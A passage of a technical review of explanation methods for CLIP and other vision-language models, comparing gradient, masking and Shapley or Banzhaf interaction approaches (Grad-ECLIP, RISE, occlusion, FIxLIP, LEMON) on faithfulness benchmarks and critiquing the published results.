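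The loosened attention map also mattered more for COCO captions than for ImageNet. Removing it lowered Grad-ECLIP's score from 0.137 to 0.118 on ImageNet, from 0.033 to 0.001 on COCO image retrieval, and from 0.051 to −0.009 on COCO caption retrieval.

To test the word scores, they left the image unchanged and deleted or inserted up to five caption words, one at a time, in the order of importance given by the scores.

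| Method | Finding the picture | Finding the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| GAME | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Rollout | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| M2IB | −0.21 | −0.40 |
| Raw attention | −0.28 | −0.46 |

These are differences between the published insertion and deletion scores. The paper's own column of differences appears to swap the two values for Grad-ECLIP. Rollout multiplies the attention maps of successive layers and uses no gradients. M2IB did far worse on words than on images. When the caption kept only the words M2IB scored highest, CLIP almost never found the right picture, so a method that produces faithful image maps may not produce faithful word scores.

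Grad-ECLIP's lead over GAME on words depends partly on how many text layers it uses. With only the last layer, its scores would have been −0.006 and 0.011, below GAME's. Zhao and colleagues tested different numbers of layers on the same COCO images they used to compare the methods, which gives their own method some advantage. The advantage is probably small, because Grad-ECLIP was ahead of GAME with every number of layers they tried from two to twelve.

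The word test also omits the simplest masking method, deleting each word in turn and recording the drop in the score. For a ten-word caption, this takes ten runs of the text encoder and one of the image encoder. Gradients are therefore much faster than masking for images, but not for short captions.

Deleting words could also test Zhao and colleagues' inference that CLIP relies on concrete words and makes little use of positions. Across the 1,000 most frequent words in the COCO captions, Grad-ECLIP gave higher scores to words that people rate as concrete, and concreteness explained 32% of the variation. Replacing "sphere" with "left sphere" barely changed the image map. Comparing CLIP's image-text scores with and without "left" would test the claim about positions without relying on the map.

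### The missing scores for RISE

Zhao and colleagues left masking and Shapley methods out of the faithfulness tables because they are black-box methods and require a lot of computation. At 6.24 seconds per image, RISE would have needed about three and a half days for all 50,000 ImageNet images on one card, but less than two hours for a sample of 1,000. They call RISE the worst method for CLIP based on how sensible its maps look in example pictures, but a noisy map can still rank the important pixels correctly.

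The paper's user study doesn't settle the matter either. Thirty-four people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a picture. They were right 67.6% of the time without explanations and 80.0% with Grad-ECLIP's maps. Everyone did the round without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 is one-sided; a two-sided test would give about 0.066. The study also didn't include a group that saw maps from another method.

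### Masks taken from CLIP's own features

*gScoreCAM* (2022) includes scores for RISE on CLIP, but they measure how well it locates objects rather than its faithfulness. Chen, Li and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted area of each map and compared it with the true position of the object named in the text. They mostly used a large convolutional version of CLIP.

gScoreCAM is a hybrid that uses gradients to choose the masks for an existing masking method, ScoreCAM. ScoreCAM makes its masks from the 3,072 feature maps of the last convolutional layer, rather than at random, by enlarging each map to the size of the image. CLIP's score for each masked image then sets the weight of that feature map in the explanation. gScoreCAM first runs one backward pass to find the 300 feature maps with the largest average gradients, and masks the image only with those.

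| Method | Forward passes | Seconds | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.21 | 38.9 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| gScoreCAM | 301 | 7.40 | 56.6 | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| ScoreCAM | 3,073 | 55.75 | 57.8 | 20.4 | 15.8 |
| RISE | 8,001 | 166.57 | 41.4 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

The last three columns give the percentage of correct boxes. Most ImageNet-v2 pictures have one central object, COCO pictures show crowded scenes, and PartImageNet tests whether a method can locate parts of objects, such as a bird's wing. RISE used the most passes and had the lowest accuracy on COCO and PartImageNet. On ImageNet-v2, both RISE and Grad-CAM did worse than a fixed blob in the middle of the picture, which scores 52.5% according to Chen and colleagues.

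The kind of mask mattered more than the number of masks. When Chen and colleagues used 300 randomly chosen feature maps as masks, accuracy was 55.1% on ImageNet-v2 and 18.6% on COCO, well above RISE with 8,000 random grids. Choosing the maps by gradient added only 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points, respectively. gScoreCAM is therefore faster than ScoreCAM mainly because 300 feature maps are enough.

On CLIP's Vision Transformer, gScoreCAM's extra runs did not help it locate more objects. It located 12.7% of COCO objects in 0.84 seconds, while HilaCAM, a gradient-and-attention method from the same developers as GAME, located 12.8% in 0.26 seconds.

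RISE took 27 times as long here as in the Grad-ECLIP study, but here it ran on an older graphics card (a GTX 1080 Ti) and with a different version of CLIP. The ratio of RISE's running time to Grad-CAM's changed less, from 547 to 793. Ratios measured on the same machine are therefore a better guide to how slow a method is than times in seconds.

In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) repeated this kind of test on paintings, with motifs such as angels, saints and their attributes. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30% of the total area the two boxes covered together.

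| Method | Type | IconArt | ArtDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | patch features compared with text | 28.8 | 52.3 |
| LeGrad | gradients | 27.2 | 43.8 |
| ScoreCAM | masking | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| gScoreCAM | masking, chosen by gradients | 23.4 | 38.2 |
| Grad-CAM | gradients | 13.9 | 26.8 |

The masking methods again did better than Grad-CAM, but LeGrad, a newer gradient method, did better still. LeGrad ran on the Vision Transformer version of CLIP and the others on the convolutional version, so part of the difference may come from the model. ScoreCAM's lead over Grad-CAM comes mostly from large objects, where it was right 62% of the time on IconArt, compared with 25% for Grad-CAM. For objects that cover less than 1% of the painting, Grad-CAM did slightly better, at 6.7% compared with 4.3%.

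Schneider also asked 33 people to mark the relevant parts of seven paintings and then rank the maps by how well they matched those parts. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest, and Grad-CAM and two of its variants ranked lowest. Like the box tests, this measures agreement with people, not faithfulness.

Schneider describes CLIP Surgery as extremely efficient because it needs only one modified forward pass. Yet in the Grad-ECLIP study, CLIP Surgery took 2.94 seconds, 178 times as long as Grad-ECLIP. Neither study explains the discrepancy, which may come from the implementation.

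None of these comparisons includes LIME. Schneider deliberately excluded CLIP-LIME, an adaptation of LIME to CLIP, because it introduces additional settings.

### Occlusion in a benchmark of three networks

Occlusion, one of the simplest masking methods, slides a square over the image and scores each position by the drop in the model's confidence when the square is there. Like other methods that mask one unit at a time, it counts the full effect of an interaction for every region involved and misses regions that can replace one another.

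Kowsar and colleagues compared occlusion with ten gradient methods on ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer trained on labelled images, and CLIP's image encoder. They used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet and ten medical datasets, ranging from CT scans to microscope slides, and scored only images that the network classified correctly. Occlusion with a 10-by-10-pixel square, moved 10 pixels at a time over a 224-by-224-pixel image, takes about 500 forward passes.

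They ranked the methods on six measures. Besides deletion and insertion, these were:

- PIC and AIC, which restore the top-ranked regions of a blurred image. PIC tracks the model's confidence and AIC tracks whether the class is right.
- Infidelity, which adds small random noise to the image and compares the change in output with the change that the explanation predicts.
- Sensitivity to small changes in the input.

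| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 11 | 7 |

These are ranks across all the datasets. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference between the Vision Transformer and CLIP to training, since the two have the same basic architecture. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions rather than to separate classes, which they think makes gradients less reliable and favours occlusion.

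The paper's supplement weakens this conclusion. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad ranks first for CLIP and occlusion third in the main table, but in the supplement a variant of integrated gradients called IG-IDGI ranks first and occlusion seventh. Over all 11 datasets, the supplement's ranks for CLIP average 4.6 for Grad-CAM and 5.2 for occlusion, which reverses the top two places.

The supplement's ImageNet scores for CLIP also give little support to the idea that its gradients are unreliable:

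| Method | Gradients or masked runs | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-IDGI | 50 | 0.295 | 0.062 | 0.153 | 3.33 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 125 or 1,250 | 0.397 | 0.068 | 0.204 | 3.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.384 | 0.248 | 0.299 | 3.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 50 | 0.298 | 0.068 | 0.339 | 5.17 |
| SmoothGrad | 25 | 0.360 | 0.067 | 0.814 | 5.50 |
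| Occlusion | about 500 | 0.289 | 0.145 | 0.494 | 6.83 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0.173 | 0.093 | 0.351 | 7.67 |

Integrated gradients did better than occlusion on both insertion and deletion with a tenth as many passes. (For the combination with SmoothGrad, the main text gives 50 steps on 25 noisy copies, but the supplement gives 25 steps on 5.) Grad-CAM had the second-highest insertion score but the worst deletion score of all 11 methods. This fits its low score in the Grad-ECLIP study, where deletion counted for half of the score.

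The deletion scores may be somewhat unfair to occlusion, which can rank only whole squares. Integrated gradients rank single pixels, so the test removes pixels scattered over the image, which may disrupt the model more than removing the same number in solid squares.

Occlusion's high rank on the medical images depends partly on a doubtful measure. PIC and AIC have identical values throughout the supplement, so the average rank counts one result twice. On six of the ten medical datasets, occlusion with CLIP scores exactly 0.500 on both, with no variation between images, and this is the best or joint best value each time. Kowsar and colleagues warn that PIC and AIC fail on two datasets where ResNet-50 put every image in the same class, and all the values for those datasets are also 0.500.

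Occlusion had the highest insertion score for CLIP on seven of the ten medical datasets, which is better evidence in its favour, but its deletion scores were often among the worst. On retinal images, for example, its insertion score of 0.929 was the best of the 11 methods and its deletion score of 0.905 was the worst.

The benchmark used only CLIP's image encoder, so it doesn't show whether occlusion or Grad-CAM better explains why a picture matches a caption. For the medical datasets, it used a version of the encoder adapted to medical images.

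### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Kowsar and colleagues define the sensitivity of an explanation g at the input x as

SENS = max ‖g(x + e) − g(x)‖, over all changes e with ‖e‖ ≤ r

where r is the largest change allowed. They rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 first, so the measure reflects changes in the pattern and not in the overall size of the scores.

On ImageNet, occlusion's sensitivity was 0.467 for the Vision Transformer and 0.494 for CLIP, but exactly 0 for ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to occlusion's lack of randomness. This can't be the reason, because occlusion is just as deterministic on the other two networks, and determinism guarantees the same map only when the image is unchanged. An average of 0.000 with no variation between images looks more like a measurement fault than perfect stability.

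The paper's main conclusion about sensitivity is that it varies much more between methods than infidelity does, so stability and faithfulness need separate tests. On CLIP, sensitivity ranged from 0.153 to 0.814 and infidelity only from 0.131 to 0.150. Infidelity's narrow range may come from rescaling the maps to run from 0 to 1. Infidelity compares the change an explanation predicts with the actual change in output, so it needs scores in the units of the output. Rescaling removes those units and the distinction between positive and negative effects.

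For methods that sample randomly, sensitivity also includes variation between runs. SmoothGrad adds new noise each time it runs, so its map changes somewhat even if the image doesn't, which may contribute to its high sensitivity of 0.814. LIME would have the same problem because it draws new masks on each run. Using the same masks for the original and changed images would isolate the effect of the change.

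## FIxLIP masks image patches and words together

An explanation needs scores for pairs of units (image patches or words) to show which word goes with which part of the picture. Grad-ECLIP scores patches and words separately, and a linear surrogate scores each unit on its own even when patches and words are masked together. FIxLIP, a method for CLIP and similar dual encoders, estimates pair scores by adding a term for every pair to a surrogate like LIME's.

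### The share of each modality

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used joint masking to measure how much a model relies on each modality. They estimated a Shapley value φ for every patch and every word, and defined the text's share as

T-SHAP = (Σ |φ| over words) / (Σ |φ| over words and patches)

The rest is the image's share. Suppose two words have values of 0.3 and −0.1 and two patches have values of 0.4 and 0.2. The absolute values add up to 0.4 for the text and 0.6 for the image, so the text's share is 40%. With Aggarwal and colleagues' formula, which doesn't take absolute values, the share would be 25%.

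Other measures compare a model's accuracy with and without the image. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this comparison fails when the task is to judge whether a caption matches an image. A model that correctly rejects a mismatched pair will usually also reject the caption without the image, so its accuracy stays the same and the image appears not to matter.

For matching captions from MS COCO, the text's share averaged 50.3% for CLIP, 35.5% for LXMERT and between 57% and 64% for four versions of ALBEF. With random captions, LXMERT's text share rose to 62.8%, so the share depends on the kind of input as well as the model.

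The researchers matched the number of patches roughly to the length of the text, and used 2n + 1 random masks for n units. With 16 patches and 16 words, they estimate 32 values from 65 masks. They argue that the errors average out over a dataset. This holds for the Shapley values but not for their absolute values, because noise gives even a unit with no effect a positive absolute value. Noise therefore moves the text's share towards the proportion of units that are words, which is about half here and close to CLIP's result.

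Even exact Shapley values don't show which word works with which region. Suppose a picture has a dog patch and a cat patch, and the caption contains the words "dog" and "cat". Three invented models give the same output of 1 when everything is visible:

| Model | Output | Shapley value of each unit | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.25 for each visible unit | 0.25 | 50% |
| Correct pairs | 0.5 for the dog patch with "dog", 0.5 for the cat patch with "cat" | 0.25 | 50% |
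| Wrong pairs | 0.5 for the dog patch with "cat", 0.5 for the cat patch with "dog" | 0.25 | 50% |

LIME with joint masks and equal weights also gives every unit 0.25 in all three models.

### Scores for pairs in MultiSHAP

To tell such models apart, Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, score each combination of a patch i and a word j. For a set S of other visible units, they compare four runs of the model:

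Δᵢⱼ(S) = f(S, i, j) − f(S, i) − f(S, j) + f(S)

In the additive model, this difference is always zero. In the model with the correct pairs, it is 0.5 for the dog patch with "dog" and zero for the dog patch with "cat". MultiSHAP averages the difference over random sets S. A positive average means the patch and the word add more together than separately, and a negative average means they conflict or are redundant.

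In one example, a model was asked for the colour of a white bottle top in a fridge and answered "orange". The scores showed strong positive interactions between the question and colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. Plain Shapley values could not have linked those objects to the question.

The number of runs grows with the number of patches times the number of words. On a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip, one explanation took 17.5 seconds with 32 random sets and 70.0 seconds with 128. The published algorithm uses each random set only for pairs in which both units are hidden, so if each unit is visible half the time, 128 sets give about 32 differences per pair.

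This makes the summary scores hard to interpret. Wang and Wang divide the sum of the positive interactions by the sum of all absolute interactions, and report averages between 0.52 and 0.56 on four datasets. Pure noise centred on zero would give 0.5. They also didn't test whether MultiSHAP is more faithful than gradient methods.

### A surrogate with a term for every pair

FIxLIP estimates all pairs at once by regression. It comes from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. For a mask z over n patches and words, the surrogate is

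g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

The pairs include two patches or two words as well as a patch and a word. FIxLIP chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ_z p^|z| (1 − p)^(n − |z|) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where |z| is the number of visible units and f(z) is CLIP's score for the masked input. The weight in front of the squared error is the probability of drawing the mask z if each unit stays visible with probability p, independently of the rest. In practice, FIxLIP draws masks in this way and gives each one equal weight in the regression. With p = 0.5, all possible masks count equally. With p = 0.7, an average of 70% of the units stay visible, so the inputs look more like those CLIP was trained on.

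LIME also favours lightly masked inputs, but only by giving them more weight in its kernel, which can't make up for how rarely its random masks produce them. In FIxLIP, with p = 0.7 and 60 units, about one mask in four hides a quarter of the units or less. FIxLIP's surrogate also includes pair terms, which LIME's lacks.

The pair coefficients are called weighted Banzhaf interactions, a concept from game theory. The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, is a unit's average effect over all subsets of the other units, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders in which units can be added. Marichal and Mathonet introduced the weighted version for pairs in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010), as the leading coefficients of a weighted least-squares fit. Each is the average of the four-run difference Δᵢⱼ(S) over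 sets S drawn with keep-probability p. FIxLIP and MultiSHAP therefore average the same quantity but can weight the sets differently.

### Back to an ordinary saliency map

Baniecki and colleagues convert the result into one score per unit with the formula

sᵢ = wᵢ + p × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

In the earlier example with one region and one word, the output was 0.1v + 0.2t + 0.6vt. The surrogate fits this exactly, with an interaction of 0.6. The converted scores depend on p:

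| Keep-probability p | Region | Word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Close to 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The scores for p = 0.5 match those of joint LIME with equal weights, and the scores for p close to 1 match those from masking one unit at a time. More generally, with enough masks, a linear surrogate without pair terms would give the same map as the conversion if it used the same keep-probability and equal weights. FIxLIP therefore adds pair terms to LIME, but a user who looks only at the converted map doesn't see them.

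The single terms are easy to misread if the model combines more than two units. Suppose the output is 1 only if a region and the words "red" and "bus" are all visible, and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, the best surrogate has a constant of 0.125, a coefficient of 0.5 for each of the three pairs and a coefficient of −0.25 for each single unit. The single terms are negative even though hiding a unit never raises the output. The converted score for each unit is 0.25, which is correctly positive. Baniecki and colleagues show single terms as coloured patches and words, with blue for negative ones, so a blue word doesn't necessarily lower the score.

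### Reusing encodings in a dual encoder

Like DIME, FIxLIP can reuse the vector of each masked input because CLIP encodes images and text separately. It draws masks for the image and the text separately, then scores every masked image against every masked text. With m masked images and m masked texts, 2m encodings give m² scores. For example, 1,000 of each require 2,000 encodings and give a million scores.

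In the main experiments, FIxLIP used 2²¹ scores, about 2.1 million. The numbers of masked images and masked texts depend on how many patches and words there are. For an image with 49 patches and a caption of 15 words, FIxLIP uses about 4,700 masked images and 440 masked texts.

A million scores from reused encodings carry less information than a million independent runs, because an unusual masked text affects 1,000 scores. Baniecki and colleagues proved that the estimate of the surrogate's squared error remains unbiased. They also proved that, with m masked images and m masked texts, its variance lies between what m² and m/2 independent masks would give. For m = 1,000, the million scores therefore carry as much information as between 500 and a million independent ones. The theorem alone does not establish that reuse is worthwhile, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

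The FIxLIP paper reports that reuse made the model runs more than 20 times faster, and the whole explanation about 5 times faster, than with the usual way of estimating Shapley interactions. If the time spent drawing masks and fitting the surrogate is the same in both procedures, these figures imply that about four fifths of FIxLIP's running time goes to steps other than running CLIP.

A fusion model such as LXMERT allows no comparable saving. Its cross-modality layers depend on both masks, so a million combinations require a million runs of these layers. Storing the output of the earlier layers, which process each modality separately, would not reduce that number.

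### Too many pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. A version of CLIP with 196 patches, given a text of 30 tokens (words or fragments of words), has 226 units and 226 × 225 / 2 = 25,425 pairs. Solving the regression in the standard way would require a matrix of about 658 million numbers, or 5 gigabytes at the usual precision.

Baniecki and colleagues therefore first score each unit, which takes little computation, and keep only the 72 units with the largest absolute scores. This leaves 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs and shrinks the matrix to about 55 megabytes. Their rule for dividing the 72 units between text and image keeps 10 tokens and 62 patches in this case. Alternatively, FIxLIP can keep all units but only the 196 × 30 = 5,880 pairs that join a patch and a token.

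The filter can remove the units that FIxLIP is supposed to explain. If a patch raises the model's score with one word and lowers it equally with another, the two effects cancel. The patch's own score is then near zero, so the filter drops it even though both interactions are strong.

Another way to reduce the number of units is to group tokens. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) applied FIxLIP to a medical version of CLIP. This model splits "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". They used a grammar parser to group such fragments and hid each group as a whole. On captions of fewer than ten words, grouping raised the area between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79, where higher is better. On captions of more than 30 words, single tokens did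 slightly better. Grouped and single tokens are hard to compare on this test because removing one group can remove several words at once.

Rymarski and colleagues also found that, with single tokens as the units, the surrogate fitted long captions poorly by adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalises extra coefficients. They attribute this to the number of units, which exceeded 70. But they used 50,000 masks. Even with a coefficient for every pair among 70 units, the penalty would increase the unexplained variation by only about 5%, so the poor fit probably has some other cause.

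### Insertion and deletion with pairs

Baniecki and colleagues compared FIxLIP with gradient methods on the 1,000 picture-caption pairs from MS COCO that CLIP scored highest. The results therefore apply to good matches, not to captions that CLIP scores low. FIxLIP hid patches by setting their normalised pixels to zero, which leaves a uniform colour. It hid words by excluding them from the text encoder's attention.

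The researchers also changed the insertion and deletion tests. For each k, FIxLIP searches for the set of k units with the highest predicted score, rather than following a single ranking of the units. A patch can belong to the best set of ten units but not the best set of eleven, perhaps because a newly added word makes it redundant. They measured the area between the curves for the best and worst sets.

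FIxLIP did better than Grad-ECLIP, GAME and XCLIP, a gradient method that scores patch-word pairs. It also found patches or words whose removal raised CLIP's score. Grad-ECLIP can't identify such patches because it replaces negative patch scores with zero. FIxLIP did better partly because it can choose a new set of patches and words at every step. This helps find the parts of an input that suffice for a match, but it doesn't help someone who reads a heat map from the most to the least important patch.

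As expected, FIxLIP did better with a keep-probability of p = 0.7 when up to half of the input was missing, and with p = 0.3 when more was missing. Its faithfulness fell for the version of CLIP with 196 patches, where it also had to filter the units.

### The pointing game

To test the explanations against known answers, Baniecki and colleagues joined four ImageNet pictures into one image and wrote a text that named one to four of the objects in them. A positive interaction counts as correct if it links a word to a patch in the picture of the object it names, and a negative one counts as correct if it links a word to a patch in any other picture. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the correct interactions, divided by the same sum for all patch-word interactions.

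| Method | Scores from | Pairs | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | attention and gradients | no | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | gradients | no | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Banzhaf values | masking | no | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | masking | no | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | gradients | yes | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
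| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | masking | yes | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley version | masking | yes | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The methods without pairs could hardly have done well with several objects, because a saliency map gives a patch the same score for every word. If the map has no negative scores, even a perfect one can reach only about 0.50 with two objects, 0.33 with three and 0.25 with four. Grad-ECLIP's results are close to these limits, so they are weak evidence about the quality of its maps.

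The paper gives 0.25 as the score of a random explanation. That is correct if the random scores are all positive, since each object fills a quarter of the image. Scores with random signs would get 0.5, because half would have the correct sign. The 0.5 baseline is the better comparison for FIxLIP and XCLIP, and both are still far above it.

Running Grad-ECLIP separately on each object's name would produce a different map for each word. This would be a stronger baseline in the pointing game, but the maps would explain the scores of single-word texts instead of the full caption's score. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) describes a way to keep the full caption. The method hides sets of words, recomputes a gradient map for each set and uses the Shapley value to measure how much each word changes each patch's score. A ten-word caption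 has 1,024 possible sets, so the method needs far fewer masks than FIxLIP, though it requires access to CLIP's gradients.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues also used the pointing game to compare models. For models with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, FIxLIP scored 0.89 to 0.90 on SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder, and 0.81 to 0.85 on CLIP. They conclude that SigLIP-2 can be explained more faithfully. The scores could also mean that SigLIP-2 matches words to objects better. The correct answers come from the pictures, not the models, so a faithful explanation of CLIP should lose points if CLIP confuses two objects.

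### Masking or pairs

In the pointing game, the pair terms seem to matter more than the masking. With four objects, Grad-ECLIP scores 0.28 and Banzhaf values, which use masks but no pairs, score 0.35. Adding pairs raises the score to 0.83. XCLIP reaches 0.92 with gradients and no masks. However, the test favors methods with pair terms because it requires matching words with regions.

XCLIP scores image-word pairs but did poorly on insertion and deletion. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to its lack of terms for single units and for pairs within a modality. XCLIP therefore gives no separate score to a word that raises CLIP's score with almost any picture.

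The quality of the explanation also depends on how the surrogate is fitted. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) replaced FIxLIP's regression with an ensemble of decision trees and computed the interactions from the trees. On 200 pictures and captions from MS COCO, the trees gave better insertion and deletion results than the regression with 1,000 to 100,000 runs of CLIP, in about the same time. The explanations had about 60 to 72 units, so a regression with all pairs has between 1,800 and 2,600 coefficients, which is more than the number of data points when only 1,000 masks are used. The trees need less data because they use only the pairs that help to predict the output.

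FIxLIP's results from two million scores therefore don't show how well it works with the thousand runs that LIME uses by default.

### Tests with the same kind of masks

Baniecki and colleagues also drew 1,000 new masks for each input and compared each explanation's predicted scores with CLIP's actual scores. The rank correlation was about 0.5 for the other attribution methods, well below FIxLIP's. FIxLIP's surrogate therefore predicts CLIP's response to unseen masks, but the test favours FIxLIP over gradient maps for the same reason that deletion tests favour LIME.

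For each keep-probability p used in the test, the version of FIxLIP fitted with that probability did best. However, the version fitted at p = 0.7 predicted the scores for masks with p = 0.3 much better than the version fitted at p = 0.3 predicted those for masks with p = 0.7. Fitting to lightly masked inputs therefore seems safer when the later use of the explanation is unknown.

All of these masks still hid patches and words in the same way. A more independent test would fit FIxLIP with one fill value and evaluate it with another, such as blur, or would edit the picture directly. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of objects hanging between two parking meters, the strongest interaction was between the token "doll" and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". Painting over the word and running CLIP again would show how much of the match depended on it.

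### Seconds per explanation

Baniecki and colleagues say an ordinary saliency map takes about one second, but Zhao and colleagues measured only 0.0165 seconds for Grad-ECLIP. If each masked image takes 0.8 to 1.6 milliseconds, as estimated for RISE, FIxLIP's 4,700 masked images would take about 4 to 8 seconds, at least 200 times as long as Grad-ECLIP. The regression and the encoding of the texts would take additional time.

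Scoring pairs with gradients can take a lot of memory. On the CLIP version with 196 patches, XCLIP ran out of memory for texts of more than 24 tokens, which are common in MS COCO. FIxLIP could still run with its reduced set of units.

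## LEMON fits one surrogate to both modalities

LEMON (Local Explanations via Modality-aware OptimizatioN), from Qin and colleagues, is closer to LIME than FIxLIP is. It hides image and text units together, uses 800 masks, and fits one linear surrogate with no coefficients for pairs of units. FIxLIP used about two million scores per explanation in its main experiments, partly because its surrogate has a coefficient for every pair. LEMON differs from LIME in how it measures the distance between a masked input and the original, and in the penalty that determines which units stay in the surrogate.

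Before LEMON, *MusicLIME* (Sotirou, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2024) fitted one linear surrogate to both the words of a song's lyrics and the parts of its recording, using 5,000 masks per song.

### A separate distance for each modality

With LIME's usual distance, an input without its question counts as nearly identical to the original. LEMON instead computes one distance for the image and one for the text, then combines them using weights that sum to 1. Each weight starts out inversely proportional to the interquartile range of that modality's distances across the masks.

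For an input with 60 superpixels and five words, each hidden half the time, the share of hidden units varies about 3.5 times as much for the words as for the superpixels, so the image starts with a weight of about 0.78 and the text with 0.22. If the combined distance is a weighted sum, a mask that hides all the words and none of the image has a distance of 0.22. The default kernel in LIME's software, exp(−D²/2ν²) with a width ν of 0.25, would give that mask a weight of about 0.67, compared with 0.99 under the usual distance and 0.14 if both modalities counted equally. The starting weights therefore correct only part of the imbalance.

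LEMON then tries other weights near the starting point. For each choice, it fits a surrogate to some of the masks and tests how well it predicts the model's outputs for the rest. It also penalises choices that leave too few effective samples, a number it calculates as

(Σᵢ πᵢ)² / Σᵢ πᵢ²

where πᵢ is the kernel weight of mask i. If 100 of the 800 masks have equal weight and the others have none, the effective number is 100. Without this check, the search could favour a kernel that fits a handful of masks very well. The search needs no new runs of the model because it reuses the same outputs.

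### The sparse group lasso

LEMON chooses the coefficients w with a sparse group lasso, a regression with two penalties. Apart from a constant factor in front of the error, it minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ × (f(xᵢ) − w₀ − w·zᵢ)² + λ × [ρ × Σⱼ |wⱼ| + (1 − ρ) × Σₘ τₘ × ‖wₘ‖]

The first term is LIME's weighted squared error. In the penalty, λ sets the overall strength, and ‖wₘ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients in modality m. The factor τₘ grows with the square root of the number of units in the modality, and LEMON also adjusts it for how much those units vary across the masks.

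The sum of absolute values is the ordinary lasso penalty, which sets small coefficients to zero individually. The other part is the group lasso penalty, which can remove a whole modality at once. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) point out in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* that the group penalty alone gives every unit in a surviving group a nonzero coefficient, so they combined the two penalties to select both groups and units within them.

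They give a simple solution when the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled. Each coefficient first moves towards zero by the lasso penalty, stopping at zero. If the length ‖wₘ‖ of what remains in a group is below the group penalty, the whole group becomes zero. Otherwise, all its coefficients shrink by the same factor, so that the length falls by the group penalty. The following invented example uses a lasso penalty of 0.1 and a group penalty of 0.2.

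| Unit | No penalty | Lasso only | Group lasso only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Word 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Word 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Superpixel 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Superpixel 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Superpixel 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |

With both penalties, the image disappears from the explanation, although its three superpixels together raise the output by 0.37. Both penalties tend to drop a modality whose effect is spread over many units, and this is more likely to happen to an image with 60 superpixels than to a text with five words. The model may therefore have used the image even if the explanation contains no image units.

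*Sparse-group boosting* (2022) describes a convention in which ρ = 1 gives the ordinary lasso and ρ = 0 gives the group lasso. Qin and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 for both CLIP and LXMERT, so the lasso dominates, but the factor τₘ keeps the group penalty from being negligible. Without the adjustment for variation, τₘ is about 7.7 for 60 superpixels and 2.2 for five words. Giving the first superpixel a coefficient of c then adds 1.67λc to the objective, compared with 1.12λc for the first word. None of their three experiments compares this penalty with a plain lasso, so the benefit of the group penalty is unknown.

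Both penalties also shrink the coefficients that remain nonzero. To correct this, LEMON can refit the coefficients of the selected units with ridge regression and leave the others at zero.

### Results on VQA v2

Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with DIME and MM-SHAP on the VQA v2 dataset. They also ran LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on one modality at a time. CLIP does not answer questions, so they combined the question and an answer into a prompt and explained the score CLIP gave to the pairing of picture and prompt. LXMERT received only the picture and the question.

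The table lists the average AOPC from a 20-step deletion test, the rank correlation between repeated runs, and the published number of forward passes. For LIME and SHAP, the passes and seconds are totals for explaining both modalities.

| Model | Method | AOPC | Stability | Forward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | LIME | 2.046 image, 2.795 text | 0.985 image, 0.953 text | 323,634 | 50.7 |
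| CLIP | SHAP | 0.140 image, 4.118 text | 0.623 image, 0.956 text | 401,100 | 37.3 |
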